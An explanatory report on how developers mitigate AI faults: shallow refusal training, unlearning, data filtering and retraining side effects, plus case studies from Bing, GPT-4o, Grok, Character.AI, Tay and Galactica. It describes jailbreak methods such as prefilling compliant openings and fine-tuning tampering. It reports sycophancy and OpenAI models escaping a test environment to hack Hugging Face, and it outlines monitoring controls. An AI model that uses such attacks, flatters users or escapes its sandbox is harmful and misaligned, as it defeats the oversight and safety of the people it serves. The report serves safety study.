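A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Retraining changes the weights so that some continuations become more likely and others less likely.

In the simplest retraining method, the developer pairs a dangerous request with a good refusal and runs the request through the model. A training program then calculates the probability of each token in the refusal and nudges the weights to raise those probabilities. After many examples, similar requests tend to produce refusals too. Preference training, such as RLHF, instead uses answers that the model writes itself.

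Neither method looks for the place where the weights store dangerous knowledge. Each rewards an outcome, and the training stops pushing once the outcome is good enough. The quickest way to get there may be to change how the answer starts. We can split the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose an untrained model opens compliantly 70% of the time and continues harmfully after 90% of those openings, so 63% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts compliant openings to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the share of harmful answers falls to 0.09%. The model would look very safe in tests with ordinary prompts, but someone who can force a compliant opening would still get a harmful answer 90% of the time.

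### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models, using 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat and base versions of each model differed mostly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens. Further into a harmful answer, their predictions were much alike.

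The researchers then gave base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal. When answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models are trained on text that includes many refusals and learn how they usually continue, so a few words were enough to make them look safety-trained.

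When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer. They call this "shallow safety alignment" and trace it to the training data, because human writers hardly ever write examples that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In preference training, a model that always opens with a refusal never generates the later part of a harmful answer, so the training can't correct it.

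An ordinary chat window does not let users write the start of the model's answer, although some services for programmers have allowed it. Other users have to get the same effect indirectly, with a message that makes a compliant opening more likely. The finding therefore helps explain many jailbreaks, but the figure of over 50% applies to people who control the answer's first words.

People who can alter a model's weights can more easily make it produce harmful output. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

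Llama 2 and Gemma are old models, and shallow refusals are partly fixable. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and suppressed unsafe text over the whole answer about three times as much as standard preference training did. The effect was still strong 100 tokens in. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the difference in models' internal activity between harmful and harmless answers becomes clearer as the answer goes on. This difference appears when software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A developer could use it to stop an answer partway through, much as the probe in Anthropic's filter does.

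Deeper refusals still leave the knowledge in the model, however.

### Unlearned knowledge that returned

Machine unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, including five that used only text and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing would score 25%.

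The table shows results for the original model and four of the eight methods. The last column shows scores out of 10 on a general test of conversation.

| Model | Score with no attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
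| Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

With no attack, all four methods appear to have removed the knowledge. Text attacks recovered some of it from some models, but almost none from the one with representation rerouting. Tampering recovered most of it from three of the four, and Che and colleagues report that 16 weight updates were enough to undo state-of-the-art methods. The exception was tamper attack resistance, which had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

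Unlearning does rather well in the table when users can only type, but a cautious developer might not put too much weight on the 28% score, because the text attacks were all single messages and a patient person can do better. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, mention earlier work in which hand-crafted attacks got past RMU after many automated ones had failed. Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more than the best text attack did, and that the two tended to succeed on the same models. Developers can therefore use tampering as a stress test even for a model whose weights never leave their servers.

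In such tests, fine-tuning might simply teach the model the missing facts again, so Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule this out. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any improvement on that fifth had to come from information still in the weights, because the retraining facts didn't reveal the answers.

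Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. The unlearning had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removing it. Some of the recovered accuracy would come from guessing, since the questions were multiple-choice, but guessing cannot explain a recovery so close to the original level.

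The researchers also used a short extra round of training to teach a model invented birthdays, then tried to make the model unlearn them. Their results suggest that recently added facts are easier to remove than facts from the original training. Developers who test unlearning on facts added this way may therefore overestimate how well it works on the knowledge they need to remove.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

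Because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. (A different O'Brien co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.) They trained one model on unfiltered data. For others, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which were about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the filter would have removed in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

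The researchers compared the filtered models with the unfiltered one and with versions of the unfiltered one treated with "circuit breaking" (listed in the table as representation rerouting). Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, and neither harmed general abilities much.

Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. The filtered models still resisted learning the forbidden subject after 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own business could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but not filtering.

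A model that resists 10,000 updates may still be retrainable, and Kyle O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more would cost an attacker little. They think finding good training material would be the main obstacle, since the harmless substitute they used and its test questions had cost their makers more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering was weakest when the prompt could supply the missing information. When the researchers put a relevant passage before the question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking resisted this, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering's weakness matters more when the chatbot can search the web than when a user has to paste in the right passage, because a user who has the passage already has most of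 the information.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger.

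They also found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which removes the worry that a model must understand a danger to decline it. But the filtered models answered common health questions correctly only about a tenth as often as unfiltered ones, so filtering would probably also worsen the warnings given by the chatbot that gives bad advice about opioids and sedatives.

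All these models are small, and the tests used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained as chatbots. There is still strong evidence that leaving the data out of training makes a difference, because the researchers trained otherwise similar models with and without it, and the difference survived attacks that had defeated every other method they tried.

The success of data filtering does not seem to extend to simple tendencies such as toxicity, an exception that Ziosi and colleagues pointed out. In two earlier studies that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a readiness to comply needs no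 precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If so, filtering is a promising way to keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen, but it would work poorly against sycophancy, which would need retraining or some other measure.

### What else a correction changes

Retraining a model to fix one fault changes weights that also affect its other behavior. The best-known side effect is false refusals, which occurred in OpenAI's experiments on instruction priority. Retraining a model to refuse less can cause worse problems.

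A developer might retrain a model to be more forthcoming on one topic after customers complain that it refuses too many questions there. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B, away from its own refusals on one topic and measured its refusals on six others.

Training Mistral to stop refusing cybersecurity requests cut its refusals there from 67% to 6%, as intended. Refusals of requests in a general safety category also fell, from 94% to 64%. Targeting the safety category did more damage. Refusals fell from 96.5% to 39.5% on questions involving religious bias and from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity, although the training had included neither. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%, so a developer who checked only its abilities would have missed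 the problem.

The side effects roughly tracked how similar the topics were in the model's internal activity. In Mistral, the safety category overlapped with all the others, and cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. A developer might use this comparison to decide which behaviors to recheck.

In other experiments with narrow training, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this "emergent misalignment" appears across model families and sizes, and that its cause is still disputed. It also distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only the loss of refusals, despite their paper's title.

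Developers may be able to avoid the worst of the broad misbehavior, while keeping the skill they trained for, by stopping training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that the misbehavior appears late in training, after the model has learned the narrow task. Stopping early was not enough in the refusal experiments, though. Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of their models that had lost less than 3% on general knowledge, and refusals on other topics had already collapsed.

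Mixing in examples of the refusals the researchers wanted to keep worked better, but the results were uneven. After training aimed at the safety category, this method brought Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity back to 69.5%, slightly above its original level, but its refusal rate on bias recovered only to 56.5%. Developers can protect the behaviors they think to include in the training mix, but they have to test whether training has changed the others.

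## What public incidents show about session limits, prompt edits and withdrawals

Developers rarely have time for controlled experiments when a product misbehaves, but public incidents can show how fast each kind of mitigation takes effect and sometimes whether the fault came back. Like a medical case report on a single patient, an incident can prove that a fault can return after a mitigation, but it can't show how often that mitigation works.

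### Five turns with Bing Chat

Microsoft launched a preview of a chatbot inside its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) describes how, within days, researchers and journalists had made the chatbot "emotional", confused it or got it to reveal internal information. In the best-known exchange, which lasted about two hours, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

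On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". The company expected the cap to have little effect on users, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a five-turn cap. If each question and each reply counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, and Microsoft gave no figure for conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the cap also cut short.

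Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began raising the limits four days later. In *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" and acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate conversations. It said it was testing the product in public to find them.

More increases followed quickly. Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 turns and stopped counting ordinary searches toward it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported a new session limit of eight, but the limit soon fell back to six because of a bug, according to Neowin's *Bing chat turn limits*. A different bug could have removed the limit. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited the March 8 increase to "steady progress with quality of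 experience", according to Digital Trends (2023). Another increase followed (Windows Central, *Everything new for Bing*). Microsoft tested the one after that over a weekend, and a vice president said everything looked to be working well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Full-length sessions possible per day | Source |
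|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | 10 | Microsoft |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | 10 | Microsoft |
| About February 24 | 6 | 100 | 16 | Neowin |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | 12 | gHacks |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | 12 | Digital Trends |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | 10 | Windows Central |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | 10 | Tech Newsday |

Microsoft quadrupled the maximum session length in about six weeks. Two days before it introduced the cap, it had told users that the odd behavior tended to appear in sessions of 15 or more questions. From mid-March the cap allowed sessions that long, so any protection in them had to come from changes to the model or its instructions. In May Microsoft dropped the waiting list and announced chat history and persistent chats, moving away from sessions that users had to discard.

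### What clearing a conversation does

When a Bing session reached its limit, the chatbot stopped replying until the user clicked a broom icon, which cleared the conversation and started a new one. The limit restricted how much conversation could build up alongside the system prompt but did not change the model.

As a conversation grows, the system prompt can become a small share of the text the model reads. Suppose the prompt takes up 1,000 tokens and each turn adds 400. The prompt makes up a third of the text after 5 turns, 11% after 20, and under 5% after 50. Some researchers of long conversations have suggested that a smaller share weakens the prompt's influence. If so, short sessions help preserve it. Clearing the conversation also removes the chatbot's earlier strange replies. A language model continues the text it is given, so one declaration of love probably makes another more likely.

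Users could get around Bing's session limit, as with any session limit, by pasting the old conversation or a summary of it into a new one. Asking for Bing's internal instructions took only a message or two, and a user with an attack that fit in one message could try it 50 times a day under the first limits and 200 times a day by late March.

Bing's cap on session length was also better suited to correcting a confused model than to protecting a vulnerable user, because someone becoming dependent on a chatbot or more convinced of a delusion brings that state of mind to the next session.

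### Long conversations in ChatGPT

Two and a half years later, OpenAI described a similar weakness with more serious consequences in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), published after cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

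OpenAI had already added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and it retrained the model rather than imposing a hard cap like Bing's. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the August statement, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

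That is good evidence of progress, although OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself. Even rare failures matter with so many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 people at the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025.

OpenAI later took nearly the opposite approach to Bing's cap. It gave the model short safety summaries of earlier text so that the model could detect risks that only become clear over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI measured improvements in safe responses of 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. A session limit clears whatever was weakening the safeguards, so it may help with a model that drifts from its instructions. But it would also discard any warning signs in the user's earlier messages,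 which may do harm.

### Prompt edits as remedy and cause

OpenAI's response to the flattering version of GPT-4o is the clearest example of a prompt edit used as a temporary fix before a slower repair. By April 27, 2025, three days after the release began, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt. The rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

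Willison compares the two prompts. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the edit was a temporary workaround.

Training was the more likely cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. A new instruction could counteract the resulting tendency to flatter for a day or two, but the rollback was a better remedy because the older weights had never gone through that training.

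Still, returning to the older version only restored the earlier level of safety. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company's tests had also failed to stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since said it will treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch.

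Prompt changes both caused and ended failures in Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone altered Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. By May 16, xAI had restored the earlier prompt and called the change unauthorized, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company had given a similar explanation in February, after an edit that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation.

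After the May failure, xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. These were mostly administrative controls on the company's own staff, and Grok failed again less than eight weeks later. Late on July 7, an update reactivated old instructions. Grok praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

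To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered. It traced the behavior to lines telling Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. In a thread full of hate speech, the instruction about tone led Grok to produce more of it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to a different instruction, added the weekend before, that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on July 8, the same day it took Grok's replies offline, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

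A version of the second instruction soon returned. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims but called for "empirical evidence". Within about a week, the "MechaHitler" name had resurfaced in a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a meme about the earlier failure and gave that name as its own. In response, xAI edited the prompt again, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company had also said it was working on a fix to the model itself, because Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

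A developer can stop a failure within minutes by editing the prompt, but the Grok cases show that an employee can cause one just as fast. A technical lock that blocks unreviewed edits would be more reliable than a rule against making them, although the July update suggests that code can also introduce bad instructions by accident. Restoring a prompt also may not restore the old behavior. The Decoder found that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder after xAI had removed the February instructions, which suggests that the company was also influencing the model in some other way.

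### Blocking a feature on one route

In late 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more and cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The company's first restriction, on January 9, 2026, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A payment requirement may deter anonymous abuse, but it doesn't stop subscribers from making the same images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still generated images for people who hadn't paid.

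Five days later, X announced a stronger measure. The German broadcaster DW reports that the company blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also stopped users from generating such images on X where they are illegal. This kind of block is an engineering control, and its value depends on whether it covers every route to the model.

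Reuters reporters tested that by submitting clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced a sexualized image in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between January 14 and 16, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, which suggests that a much more reliable safeguard was possible.

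The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many of these images, so the block probably worked where X had installed it. But the Grok chatbot continued to produce them, just as the Texas hospital that bought safer needles still had the old ones available. A think tank's analysis of user-generated Grok content from mid-January, reported by Desmarais (2026), found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. That analysis covered explicit images in general, while the Reuters test covered only images of people who had not consented.

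Regulators have acted more slowly. The European Commission announced an investigation of X on January 26. Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome in early December, when the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

### Ending open-ended chat for minors

Several lawsuits had accused Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personalities, of endangering children. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reports that it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime, with further reductions to follow. Microsoft had started with a strict limit and relaxed it as confidence grew, whereas Character.AI used a limit as a transition to removing the feature for minors.

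This restriction comes close to elimination for the minors it reaches. They can still create videos and stories with the characters, but they can no longer have the kind of conversation at issue. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also says the restriction began on November 25.

Character.AI's restriction on users under 18 depends on its age check, because a teenager who passes as an adult gets the full product. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about the planned verification, though child safety advocates praised the move. The restriction also did nothing for a vulnerable 19-year-old, because adults kept access to open-ended chat.

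### Taking a model offline

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, went live on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist abuse, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. Switching Tay off stopped the posts at least as completely as any adjustment to the product could have.

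A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The bot posted about taking drugs and kept repeating the same message until the company took it down again. An operator can therefore undo a withdrawal by mistake, even though users can't undo one by typing.

Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica in November 2022 after three days. Meta had trained the model on scientific papers and offered it as a tool for summarizing research and writing scientific articles. Users soon showed that it could write authoritative-sounding articles about things that were false or absurd. Closing the website removed the easiest way to use the model, but Meta had also published the weights, so people could still run their own copies.

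Withdrawing Galactica did little to reduce fabricated science overall. Meta had removed one product, but the problem was common to language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later, and it also invented facts and references. Withdrawal may still have been the right decision for Meta, because a tool sold as a source of scientific knowledge invites more trust than a general chatbot.

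Developers can also withdraw a model from internal work. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The harm came from models under test, with no public user trying to provoke them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists changes at several levels of the hierarchy. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research work where they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. These pauses were temporary forms of elimination. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

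OpenAI then strengthened its engineering controls by isolating risky work more thoroughly and designing the network so that one breach would not give a model internet access. It also extended alignment training to more stages of development. This training acts on the model itself, but it depends on the model behaving as trained.

OpenAI's new monitoring combines engineering and administrative controls. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so dangerous activity might continue for about an hour. An automatic barrier would act sooner but would also interrupt more legitimate work. The monitoring adds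 roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

The company said it made the changes because of the Hugging Face incident and because it had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. The pause and the other measures therefore can't all count as a response to the July failure.

### Comparing the cases

The table measures speed from the product's launch or the start of the faulty update where the date is known.

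| Case | Fault | First mitigation | Speed | What followed | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Abusive posts | Withdrawal | 16 hours | Accidental relaunch a week later | The bot misbehaved again, though differently |
| Galactica, 2022 | Convincing false science | Withdrawal of the demonstration | 3 days | Weights stayed available | It remained in the published model |
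| Bing Chat, 2023 | Strange replies in long sessions | Session limit | 10 days | Limits quadrupled by late March | Unclear, since the model changed too |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | Prompt edit | About 3 days | Rollback took another day or so | Rollback removed the added flattery, but related weaknesses remained |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unprompted political claims | Earlier prompt restored | Within about 2 days | Promises of review and monitoring | A different prompt failure followed in July |
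| Grok, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler | Replies paused | 16 hours | Instructions removed | The "MechaHitler" name returned within about a week |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Alleged harm to minors | Daily time limit | After months of lawsuits | End of open-ended chat for minors | Depends on age checks |
| Grok images, 2026 | Sexualized images of real people | Paid access on X | Weeks | Technical blocks on X | Yes, in later tests |
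| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Escape from a test environment | Pause of risky research work | Immediately after the incident | Isolation, monitoring and training | Unclear |

Prompt edits and withdrawals are quick to apply, but when they are applied depends more on the company's decisions than on the measure itself. Microsoft could presumably have capped Bing's sessions on the second day. It took ten days because someone had to notice the fault, understand it and decide that shorter conversations were worth the complaints.

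Most of the cases combine several changes, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday, so there was little time to observe the edit alone. The effects of its later changes on mental health are even harder to separate, because the company retrained the model, expanded access to hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added break reminders. It then estimated that undesired answers in several categories had fallen by 65% to 80%. Its laboratory tests of different models on the same kinds of difficult conversation are better evidence about the retraining.

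The cases also lack a comparison group. Bing was new in February 2023, and many people were trying to provoke it for fun or for an article. As the novelty wore off, reports of strange conversations would probably have declined even without a cap. Microsoft could have tested the cap by giving it to a random half of users for a short time and comparing their conversations with everyone else's. Companies already run such trials before launching updates, but leaving some users without a safeguard would be hard to justify if the danger were serious.

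Reuters' comparison of Grok with other chatbots shows that Grok was less safe on these requests. It doesn't isolate the effect of the January restrictions, because the products also differ in their training, filters and staffing, and Reuters had not run the same test before X introduced the restrictions.

Public incidents provide stronger evidence that a mitigation failed than that it worked. The Reuters images prove that Grok's restrictions left gaps, but an absence of complaints about another product might only mean that nobody checked.

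Bad answers are also much more visible in some products than in others. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations a day and give a bad answer in one of every 10,000, which makes 100 bad answers a day each. If one chatbot replies in public, all 100 are visible, but if the other replies in private and 1% of affected users post a screenshot, the public sees only one. Grok's public replies on X may therefore explain part of its prominence in this history, though the Reuters comparison suggests that its safeguards were also weaker.

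Databases of AI incidents can inherit the same bias. An entry from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, titled *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), summarizes the Reuters investigation, so it should not be counted as a second confirmation. Reporters have little to write about when a mitigation prevents harm, so a collection built from news stories will contain too few successes to estimate how often any measure works.

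## When temporary mitigations become permanent

Several of these companies replaced or relaxed their first mitigation within weeks, but Google kept one in place for at least eight years. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops a problem from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause and may take time because the model itself has to change. A stopgap contains a problem until a fix is ready. It can become permanent because no fix is ever developed, or because nobody removes the stopgap once the fix is in place.

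### Eight years without gorillas

In May 2015, Google released Photos, a stand-alone app that labeled the people, places and things in users' pictures to make the pictures searchable. On June 28, the programmer Jacky Alciné found that it had labeled pictures of Alciné and another Black person as "gorillas", according to *Google apologizes photos app tags two black people gorillas* (2015). Google apologized and stopped the app from applying that label to anything. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that a Google executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

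The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) cites two former Google employees who said the error arose because the company had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and too few employees had tried the feature before its release. The obvious remedy was therefore to train on more varied images, and blocking the label was a stopgap.

In 2018, the magazine Wired found that the block was still in place. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites Wired's finding that Google had simply stopped returning the label, even for pictures of gorillas. Wired also found that Google Lens, a newer tool for searching the web with a photo, couldn't identify a gorilla.

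In 2023, The New York Times tested Google Photos with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Searches found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. The only primates the app found were lemurs. Apple's photo app had the same gap, apparently because Apple had adopted a similar block. Google Lens didn't label a picture of a gorilla but returned pictures of other gorillas, so the software could evidently recognize the animal and Google was withholding the label.

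A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labeling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". That position is reasonable, since the block mostly inconveniences people with zoo photos. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who joined Google after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people seldom need to label a gorilla and repeating the mistake would do real damage.

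But the block covered only a few labels, while the fault was in the training images and could appear elsewhere. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google rushed to fix it before release. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch found that a Google image service had labeled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun". Google says it has diversified its image collections since 2015. Users of Photos couldn't judge whether that had worked, because the app never applied the labels that would have shown it.

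The app's current behavior is less clear. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit page, says the block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident. Google has since introduced a search in Photos that runs on its Gemini models, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users would get a switch to return to the classic version. The 2023 test may not reflect how either kind of search works now.

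### Corrections that left Claude's instructions

In 2023, The New York Times compared Google's block with the limits on Bing's chatbot, citing both as cases of a company restricting a faulty feature instead of fixing it. Microsoft had already relaxed its limits considerably by then, so even crude stopgaps don't always last. The system prompts for Anthropic's Claude models contain the best record of stopgaps that developers later removed.

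Anthropic publishes the main prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, including older versions, and outsiders compare them. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do wrong. In May 2025, for example, Willison quoted instructions for Claude to number letters before counting them and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems.

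*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (Breunig, 2025) calls such lines "hot-fixes" and found that all the ones in the Claude 3.7 prompt were gone from the Claude 4 prompt. The new model could still count the R's in "strawberry", so retraining had probably made the counting instruction unnecessary. The Claude 4 prompt added a hot-fix telling the model never to begin by praising the user's question. Breunig attributes this to the uproar over GPT-4o's flattery a month earlier, which came too late for Anthropic to retrain Claude 4.

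Similarly, the prompt for Anthropic's coding tool shrank from 188 lines to 169 that September, when a new model, Sonnet 4.5, arrived. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) concludes that some of the removed hot-fixes had become part of the model.

*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes two further deletions. One was an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably removed because the new model no longer overused them. The other was a statement that Donald Trump was president. Opus 4.6 needed this statement because its knowledge was out of date and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7 had reliable knowledge up to January 2026, a year after the inauguration.

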